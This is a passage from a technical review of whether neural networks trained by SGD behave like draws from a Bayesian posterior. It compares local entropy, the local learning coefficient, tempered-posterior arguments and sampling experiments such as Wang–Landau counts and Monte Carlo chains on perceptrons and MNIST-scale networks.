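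The scale g raises a further problem in networks with continuous weights, where it corresponds to the length of the weight vector and usually grows during training. Baldassi and colleagues expect that a local search will enter a dense region and stay there if it starts at a small scale and raises it slowly. But at a large enough final scale, at least in the binary model, the equilibrium measure again concentrates on the narrow solutions that form the majority. A posterior built from the final loss would then describe those narrow solutions, even though cross-entropy had guided the search to the dense region. Which solutions the search finds depends on how the scale changes as well as on the loss, which fits Baldassi and colleagues' finding that SGD reached wider minima when the scale grew slowly.

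Cross-entropy is still the most convincing of the static repairs. Practitioners choose it before training for reasons unrelated to dense regions, and the calculation predicts dense surroundings without being adjusted to match an algorithm's output. But this prediction applies to minimizers at suitable scales, and anyone using it for SGD must also say which scale matters.

### Using local entropy as the energy

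The measure used to reveal the dense regions, with weights exp(yNS(w, d)), is also a Gibbs measure, so equilibrium methods can describe these regions. But using it requires choosing y and the distance d.

Some algorithms implement this measure, and their designers set its parameters in advance. In the 2019 experiments with focusing belief propagation, for example, y (the number of coupled copies) was usually 10, and the attraction between the copies increased until they coincided. Barbier's Monte Carlo search also starts from a measure chosen in advance, the connected ensemble, which weights solutions by the paths that lead on from them.

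SBPI and SGD have no parameters corresponding to y or d. The 2015 comparison with SBPI used the largest y that the calculation allowed, which left only d free. Setting d = 0.025 matched SBPI's error at every density tested. Because one value worked for all densities, the agreement is not just a result of choosing d to fit. But a larger d gives a lower predicted error, and the SBPI rule gives no reason to choose 0.025 over, say, 0.05.

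Other algorithms would need other parameters. One could describe the narrow minima that least-action learning finds with a smaller y, but only after measuring how narrow they are.

For SGD, the noise might determine y and d. Huang and Deng explain that the noise from the batches is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, so it drives the weights out of sharp minima more easily than out of flat ones. This acts like a bias towards high local entropy, though they add that some kinds of label noise can reverse it. A theory that derived y and d from the learning rate, the batch size and the label noise would make predictions, including when SGD should end in sharper minima.

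### Conditioning on the weights that training found

The local learning coefficient avoids the whole comparison between isolated and dense solutions, because it depends only on the neighbourhood of the trained weights w*. The quantity behind it is the local free energy,

−ln ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w′)) × prior(w′) dw′, over all w′ within a distance r of w*,

where Lₙ is the average training loss on n samples. The local entropy that *Entropy-SGD* uses is

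ln ∫ exp(−f(w′) − (γ/2)|w′ − w|²) dw′.

If f is the total training loss nLₙ and the prior is flat, the local free energy and the local entropy are nearly the same quantity with opposite signs. The first uses a ball with a sharp edge, and the second uses a Gaussian window of width 1/√γ. As γ grows, the window narrows and the smoothed landscape approaches the original loss. When γ is very small, the window covers so much of the weight space that the smoothed landscape is almost flat.

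The two literatures use this quantity differently. Research on local entropy compares its value at a chosen scale, while λ measures only how fast the volume shrinks and can therefore miss large differences in the volume itself. For example, suppose that the excess loss around one solution is the sum of 1,000 squared weights, and around another it is 100 times that sum. λ is 500 in both cases, but at any small tolerance the region around the second solution is ten times narrower in each of 1,000 directions, so its volume is smaller by a factor of 10^1000. This difference adds about 2,300 to the second solution's free energy, in the terms that do not grow with n. A ranking by local entropy would therefore clearly separate two solutions that tie in a ranking by λ.

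The standard estimate of λ also doesn't reflect how steep the minimum is. It averages the excess training loss over draws near w* from a posterior at inverse temperature 1/ln n, then multiplies the result by n/ln n. The draws stay closer to w* around the steeper minimum, which cancels the extra steepness, so the estimate is again about 500 if the ball is wide enough.

Conditioning on w* also gives up any account of how training got there. We can write the probability of ending at w as

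p(w) = p(region) × p(w given the region).

A local posterior models the second factor. The first factor has to come from running the algorithm or from a theory of its dynamics, and in the binary perceptron the uniform measure gets this first factor wrong.

Even the second factor can be inaccurate, because a random draw from the neighbourhood can differ systematically from the weights at its centre. In a network with 10,000 binary weights, 99% of the settings within 100 flips of a given point are exactly 100 flips away. If the density of solutions falls only slowly with distance, a random draw will almost always lie at the edge of the neighbourhood. In the 2015 experiment on MNIST, for example, solutions farther from the trained one generalized worse.

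*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) suggests another way to connect singularities with training. In Watanabe's theory, the posterior concentrates around the most singular of the best parameters as data accumulate. SGD instead searches for minimizers of a loss on one fixed data set, so the paper keeps the data fixed, lets the learning rate go to zero, and studies how the loss's singularities affect motion along the set where the loss is zero. This limit at least resembles training, which doesn't involve a growing data set. The paper leaves open whether the same ideas can explain motion among parameters that are only close to optimal.

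### When SGD samples a tempered posterior

There is a standard argument that SGD samples from a posterior whose temperature follows from the training settings. As *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains it, each step follows the true gradient plus noise from the choice of batch. If the steps are small, the batches are much smaller than the data set, and the covariance of the noise varies slowly with the weights, SGD approximates Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise. If the noise is also equally strong in every direction, the equilibrium is a tempered posterior, in which the log-likelihood is multiplied by a factor.

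Suppose the gradient of a single example has variance 1 in each direction. With learning rate η and batch size B, the equilibrium density is proportional to exp(−2BL/η), where L is the average loss. For η = 0.01 and B = 100, the exponent is −20,000 L. With 10,000 training samples, this is the posterior at β = 2. This prediction of β does not use the trained weights. Its weakness is that it assumes equal noise in every direction, while the noise in real networks is much stronger in some directions than in others.

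### The accessibility-constrained posterior

Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from the observation that, late in training, the distance the weights travel usually grows more slowly than the square root of time, which is the rate for Brownian motion. They compare this with a particle diffusing through porous rock, where narrow channels and dead ends slow it down. The pores correspond to weights with low loss, and λ measures how the volume of the pores scales. The spectral dimension d_s measures how quickly SGD spreads through the part of that volume it can reach.

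A relation from the physics of porous media then implies that the distance travelled grows like t^(d_s/(2λ)). On a length scale ξ, the effective diffusion coefficient is

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

Within a region where D is roughly constant, a steady state of SGD would have a density proportional to exp(−L/D), in units where the friction is 1. The Bayesian likelihood for m samples is exp(−mL), so raising the steady-state density to the power mD gives the likelihood, up to a constant factor. Multiplying by the prior and normalizing then gives the posterior. In this sense, SGD samples a tempered posterior that depends on which weights SGD can reach.

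Hennick and De Baerdemacker's result applies only to plain SGD with a small learning rate and large batches, and only to a local steady state, if one exists. They also show that even a small component of steady drift, on top of the slow diffusion, would eventually prevent a steady state in an unbounded space. Noise in the labels could also keep probability circulating between settings without ever reaching equilibrium.

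The hardest step to accept is replacing the noise in all directions with a single number D. The proof shows that the error from this replacement shrinks as the learning rate falls and the batches grow, but the noise itself shrinks at the same rate, and the ratio between the noise in its strongest and weakest directions does not change.

### What the experiments tested

The slow diffusion itself is well supported. Hennick and De Baerdemacker took three small language models that had already converged and trained them further on the same stories. The power law explained about 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the distance travelled. It also fitted almost perfectly for three image classifiers in the last stage of fine-tuning.

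These fits provide less evidence about the role of λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate d_s by measuring the slope of log distance against log time and multiplying it by 2λ. Their theory predicts that d_s is at most λ, and in these SGD runs it was. But when d_s is calculated this way, the inequality only requires the slope to be at most 1/2, whatever the value of λ. For a language model with a million parameters, λ was 32 and d_s was 21.4, so the slope was 0.33. When they trained the same model with Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, the slope was 0.57 and d_s exceeded λ.

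In a separate experiment, Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD with a posterior. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on 512 points from two interleaved crescents, starting from 500 random initializations, and discarded the runs that did not converge. To approximate the posterior, they ran a Langevin sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ. They then clustered the solutions and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of the posterior samples. The raw shares differed, with SGD favouring one cluster. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the shares almost agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.009.

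However, the value of ξ came from comparing the theoretical distribution with the observed SGD distribution at different scales. The close agreement therefore shows that some ξ works for this data set, not that the theory predicted the right one. The choice of ξ also determines whether D rises or falls with λ. With d_s = 10, going from a region with λ = 15 to one with λ = 20 raises D from 2 to 4 at ξ = 0.5, but lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25 at ξ = 2. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe diffusion as faster where λ is small, which is true of their formula only for ξ above 1.

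The experiment also starts its sampler from SGD solutions, so if most of the posterior mass were in regions that SGD never reaches, short sampling runs would be unlikely to find it. The experiment can test how SGD solutions are distributed among the regions SGD reaches, but it can't detect a mismatch like the one in the binary perceptron. In addition, the derivation applies only within a region of roughly constant D, whereas the experiment compares the shares of different clusters.

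A more demanding test would be to choose ξ on one set of runs, keep it fixed while changing the learning rate, batch size or data, and predict each cluster's share before training the new networks. The posterior sampler would also start from points chosen independently of SGD.

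## Trained networks compared with random draws from the posterior

The simplest sampler that doesn't use SGD is guess and check, which redraws all the weights until they fit the training data. It can't get stuck, because each guess is independent of the last. However, a network that answered at random would fit 32 examples from two classes only once in about four billion guesses, and 600 examples from ten classes once in 10^600. Real networks need fewer guesses because random weights tend to produce simple functions, but guess and check is still practical only for very small data sets.

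In 2022, Chiang and colleagues used guess and check on simple tasks and found that the random networks generalized about as well as trained ones. They proposed the "volume hypothesis", that networks which generalize well fill most of the low-loss volume, so SGD needs no bias toward them. As Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) recount in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in 2024 with up to 32 examples from two classes and found that SGD generalized better. They attributed the earlier result to the initialization and the normalization of the loss. They also found that widening the networks improved SGD's results but not those of guess and check.

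Two methods can have equal test errors and still find different networks, so Mingard and colleagues, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), compared the probability that SGD ends at a particular function with that function's posterior probability. A function here is a list of answers on a fixed set of test inputs. They trained standard networks many times and found that the two probabilities were strongly correlated. The few functions with high posterior probability also accounted for most of SGD's results. Their argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width. It also concerns functions rather than weights. Reordering 64 hidden neurons gives about 10^89 weight settings with the same function, and SGD could favour some weight settings over others without changing the function.

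In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran very long Monte Carlo chains on deep networks and found that averaging the samples' predictions beat ordinary training. But a posterior average can generalize better than single draws, as it does in the binary perceptron.

### Why a random solution can generalize

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that typical solutions generalize when a narrow teacher could have produced the labels. Suppose a draw from the prior computes the teacher's function with probability p. The solutions then make up at least a fraction p of the prior. A function with an error rate above ε fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. So, on average over data sets, solutions with an error above ε make up at most a fraction

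(1 − ε)^n / p

of all solutions. If p is 2^(−1000), about 13,600 examples are enough to keep this fraction below 1% for an error of 5%. The bound doesn't explicitly contain the number of weights. A wide network can copy a narrow teacher in many ways, which keeps p from becoming too small.

*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* proves a more exact result for networks with smooth activations and noiseless, real-valued outputs. Suppose such a network has 10,000 weights, and the weight settings that reproduce the teacher form a set of dimension 9,000. With 1,001 examples, one more than the difference between those two numbers, almost every setting that fits the examples computes the teacher's function exactly. This works because each example gives the exact value of a real number. A class label carries far less information, so the theorem does not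 apply to ordinary classification.

Neither theorem conflicts with the perceptron results, because random solutions can generalize well and still be worse than trained ones. The theorems limit the error of typical solutions but don't rule out an algorithm that does better. For a binary perceptron with 10,000 weights that learns from a teacher, p is 2^(−10,000), and the bound guarantees an error below 25% only after about 24,000 examples. According to the replica calculation, typical solutions reach that error after about 12,500 examples, and even then, other weights that could be chosen using the same data generalize better.

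### The volume around a trained network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) starts from a trained network and estimates how often a random draw would land near it. The method measures how far the weights can move in many directions before the network's predictions change by more than a set amount, then combines these distances into a volume, weighted by the distribution used to initialize the network. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10^(360,000,000), or about one in 10^12 per weight.

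Such volumes are hard to estimate because the calculation raises the distance in each direction to the power of the number of weights. A few very flat directions therefore dominate the average, and a simple random sample misses them. Scherlis and Belrose found that simple sampling gives answers millions of orders of magnitude too small, so they sample flatter directions more often and correct for the extra draws. Large overestimates are very unlikely with this method, but underestimates are not, so the true probability could be much higher than the estimate.

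They found that networks that overfit have smaller neighbourhoods than networks that generalize well, and interpreted this as support for a version of the volume hypothesis. However, the posterior probability of each kind of network also depends on how many such neighbourhoods there are. In the binary perceptron, typical solutions have no other solutions nearby, yet they vastly outnumber the solutions in dense regions. An estimate that starts from trained networks leaves out solutions that training never finds.

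Scherlis and Belrose reject the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training samples from the posterior, because even an algorithm with the correct equilibrium would need an unrealistic amount of time to reach it. They also show in a toy model that SGD gives the wrong distribution within a basin that curves more in some directions than in others. They prefer the claim that training should reach each low-loss region with a probability proportional to the prior volume of its basin, which is the set of all weights that flow towards that region. For gradient descent without noise, this is true by definition. But this claim connects SGD to the posterior only if larger basins also contain more solutions, and in the perceptron the most numerous solutions seem to be the hardest to reach.

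### Counting networks by test accuracy

Pakman and colleagues estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had between 75,958 and 151,862 binary weights and learned to classify MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing from 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes.

They used a version of the Wang–Landau algorithm, which walks through weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of the number of settings for each pair of accuracies and raises a pair's estimate each time it visits that pair. It always accepts a move to a pair with a lower estimate, but only sometimes accepts a move to a pair with a higher one. This pushes the walk towards rare pairs until it visits all pairs about equally often. The algorithm then repeats the process, raising the estimates by smaller amounts. The longest run took 27 days,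 with almost 970 million steps per walker.

The table shows results for the widest network. "Random draw" is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image. Gradient descent uses all the images at each step.

| Data | Training images | Random draw | Gradient descent | SGD | Errors of random draw ÷ errors of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 58.0% | 1.7 |
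| MNIST | 300 | 68.7% | 84.1% | 83.6% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 77.1% | 89.0% | 87.3% | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 33.4% | 61.2% | 59.0% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.0% | 77.5% | 76.9% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 68.1% | 79.6% | 79.8% | 1.6 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of training generally shrinks as the data grow. Measured in percentage points, it does shrink, from about 29 to 12 for gradient descent on MNIST, although in four of the twelve comparisons across all networks it grew again between 300 and 600 images. Measured as the ratio of the random draw's error to gradient descent's, the advantage was larger at 600 images than at 30 for all three networks on MNIST, and smaller for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

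The method also restricts which solutions the walk can reach. The walkers could visit only settings with at most five training errors and with test accuracy inside a window of ten percentage points, and they usually flipped three to nine weights per step. The walk could therefore miss solutions that lie behind barriers of more than five errors. If there are many such solutions and they generalize badly, as isolated solutions do in the perceptron, the true gap is larger than the table suggests. Pakman and colleagues plot repeated runs to show the method's variability, but those runs used only 30 images, the easiest case.

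The experiment does not test strong freezing either. In a teacher–student perceptron with 75,958 weights and 600 patterns, flipping one weight of the teacher would violate only about 1.4 constraints on average, and about a quarter of the flips would give another solution. The networks in the experiment have several layers, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that there were too few images for their solutions to be isolated.

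Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. On four tasks, they used a related method based on molecular dynamics to measure how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance, then compared the results with 40 to 200 SGD runs per task. At low training loss, the most common kind of network generally matched or beat the networks from SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues report that it disappeared in one example once the network was wide enough.

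Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Peleg and Hein to the larger data sets that Yang and colleagues used. Their own results fit this explanation, but they never reach the point at which random draws do better than trained networks. The studies also differ in their weights, tasks and samplers, so data set size may not be the only cause.

Random draws can do much better than training in networks that show grokking, where a network memorizes its training data early and starts to generalize only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) compares this delay to the way a liquid solidifies as glass instead of a crystal when it cools too quickly. Gradient-based optimizers reduce the loss so fast that they become trapped among solutions that do not generalize, even though solutions that generalize are more numerous. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarizes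 the same finding for AdamW, a common optimizer, which stays among poor solutions for a long time even though better ones are accessible and more numerous. In the perceptron, by contrast, the algorithms find unusually good solutions.

### Samplers that stay where they started

Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, tested whether a sampler could leave its starting point. They used hybrid Monte Carlo, which gives the weights a random velocity, follows their motion over the loss surface for a while, and accepts or rejects the endpoint. The acceptance rule ensures that an infinitely long run would sample the Gibbs measure.

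Zambon and colleagues trained a committee machine with 1,000 weights and 50 ReLU hidden units on 1,800 patterns with random labels. This was close to the most that gradient descent could fit, although solutions should exist for up to about 2,650 patterns. Two solutions from separate gradient-descent runs had an overlap of about 0.6. The researchers started a chain from each solution and compared samples from the same chain with samples from different chains.

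At low temperature, samples within a chain had an overlap close to 1, while samples from different chains had an overlap of about 0.63, so the chains had stayed near their starting points. Each chain had zero training error and a loss similar to its starting point's, and a researcher who ran only one could easily have concluded that it had reached equilibrium. At a temperature a thousand times higher, the overlaps within and between chains agreed, but the samples no longer fitted all the data.

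No high barrier separated the cold chains. Zambon and colleagues ran pairs of chains with an added force that acted only when the two drifted apart, and found winding paths between the solutions with zero training error. Ordinary sampling could not find these paths. In such a network, a sampler that starts from SGD solutions would return weights near them. It would appear to confirm that SGD samples the posterior even if most of the posterior lay elsewhere, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker's experiment runs this risk.

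Comparing chains can reveal that a sampler is stuck, but agreement between them does not prove that it has explored the whole posterior. All the chains may start in one accessible region and never reach a larger one. Starting them from random weights helps only partly, because they can still end up at the most accessible solutions.

With 200 patterns instead of 1,800, the chains mixed at every temperature that Zambon and colleagues tried. But they sampled the measure defined by cross-entropy, which favours large margins, so even perfect mixing does not produce typical solutions of the uniform measure. For similar low densities, the replica calculation predicts training errors along straight paths between two solutions drawn uniformly. Low-temperature draws from the cross-entropy measure lie deeper inside the solution set, and the straight paths between them have no training errors.

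### Matching test error by choosing the temperature

Hybrid Monte Carlo needs the gradient over the whole data set at every step, which is too slow for large networks. Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, use small batches instead. They measure the noise the batches add to each weight's gradient, then add enough random noise to bring the total to the level the chosen temperature requires. Their largest network had about a million weights and was trained on five million artificial examples in ten classes. At that size, hybrid Monte Carlo hardly moved, while the new sampler moved far from its starting point.

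The energy is the average loss per example, so with P examples the ordinary Bayesian posterior has temperature 1/P, which is about 2 × 10^(−7) here. At half that temperature, the likelihood of each example counts twice.

| Method | Times each example counts | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 10^(−7) | 2.0 | 17% |
| Sampling at temperature 3 × 10^(−7) | 0.66 | About 11.3% |
| Adam, stopped at the best moment | – | 11.2% |

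The average loss jumps at a temperature of about 2 × 10^(−7), which is almost exactly the temperature of the ordinary posterior. Just above it, a single draw generalizes as well as a network trained with Adam, but below it the draws overfit, as Adam does when training continues too long. Changing the temperature by a factor of three is therefore enough to change the conclusion about whether posterior draws resemble trained networks. Training with Adam also required validation data to determine when to stop, whereas the sampler could run indefinitely at the higher temperature without overfitting.

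Equal test error is weak evidence here, because about a tenth of the examples lie closer to the centre of another class than to their own. No method can get its test error much below 10%, so any two methods that learn the classes without overfitting will have similar test errors. Zambon and colleagues compared the errors of the two methods but not the positions of their weights.

To check the sampler, they compared it with hybrid Monte Carlo on a network with 11,160 weights. The average loss, training error and size of the weights agreed to within about 2%. But both samplers started from weights that Adam had trained, so they could have been stuck in the same region without this check revealing it. In the comparison with Adam on the largest network, they started the sampler from random weights, so it at least did not copy Adam's solution.

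On Fashion-MNIST, with each image reduced to 100 binary values, the sampler had a test error of about 20% over a tenfold range of temperatures, similar to the best that Adam reached. At these temperatures, each of the 60,000 images is counted roughly 30 to 330 times. The result supports describing trained networks with a very cold posterior, but it doesn't show how well the ordinary posterior, which counts each image once, would do.

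### Explaining the difference from perceptron theory

The evidence suggests that having far more weights than needed does not make a large network's typical solutions as good as trained ones. With 600 images, Pakman and colleagues' smallest network had 127 weights per image, and training still had a clear advantage. Doubling the width of the hidden layer increased SGD's advantage from 6.7 to 10.2 points on MNIST and from 8.4 to 11.7 on Fashion-MNIST. Peleg and Hein, and Yang and colleagues, also found that greater width favours SGD. By contrast, Zambon and colleagues' sampler matched Adam with only one weight for every five examples. These results agree with Baldassi and colleagues' theory for binary weights on random features, in which most solutions remain sharp and generalize poorly however large the network is.

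Small training sets explain part of the gap, but perceptron theory also predicts a gap that shrinks with more data. In the teacher–student perceptron, the gap between a posterior draw and the rounded posterior average narrows from 7 percentage points at α = 0.5 to 4 near α = 1.25, and then disappears. A shrinking gap is therefore not evidence that deep networks behave differently from perceptrons.

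Real images have much more structure than random patterns, and structure affects the region around trained weights. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, trained networks of about 2,500 weights on sets of 512 examples and varied how often neighbouring examples had different labels. Local entropy near the trained weights fell more when the labels were more mixed. On MNIST, replacing correct labels with random ones strengthened the effect. Perceptron theory with random labels may therefore exaggerate how narrow solutions are in practice. But they measured only the region around trained networks, so their experiment does not show whether structure also brings typical solutions closer to trained ones.

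Structured data do not necessarily make sampling easier. Zambon and colleagues repeated their 2025 study with about 820 photographs of cats and dogs and a network of 1,024 weights. The region between the gradient-descent solutions was broader than with random labels, but the loss surface was more rugged, and the solutions still lay on narrow spikes around that region.

The choice of loss has the clearest theoretical support. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* confirms by the replica method that raising the temperature does not end isolation in the binary perceptron when the energy is the number of errors, and traces this to the sudden jump in probability at the boundary. A pattern just past the boundary adds as much energy as one that is badly wrong, so even small changes to the weights can raise the energy sharply. If the penalty instead grows as a power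 γ of the distance past the boundary, isolation disappears at positive temperature for γ above 1/2. By the same criterion, cross-entropy at positive temperature should not produce isolated draws, because it has no jump.

The choice of sampling distribution could explain why the experiments disagree. Experiments using guess and check or Pakman and colleagues' method, which both count all solutions equally, found that trained networks generalize better than random draws. Zambon and colleagues sampled from a cross-entropy posterior at positive temperature, and their draws matched trained networks. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, weights and samplers, and none compared the test error of both kinds of draw on the same network and data.
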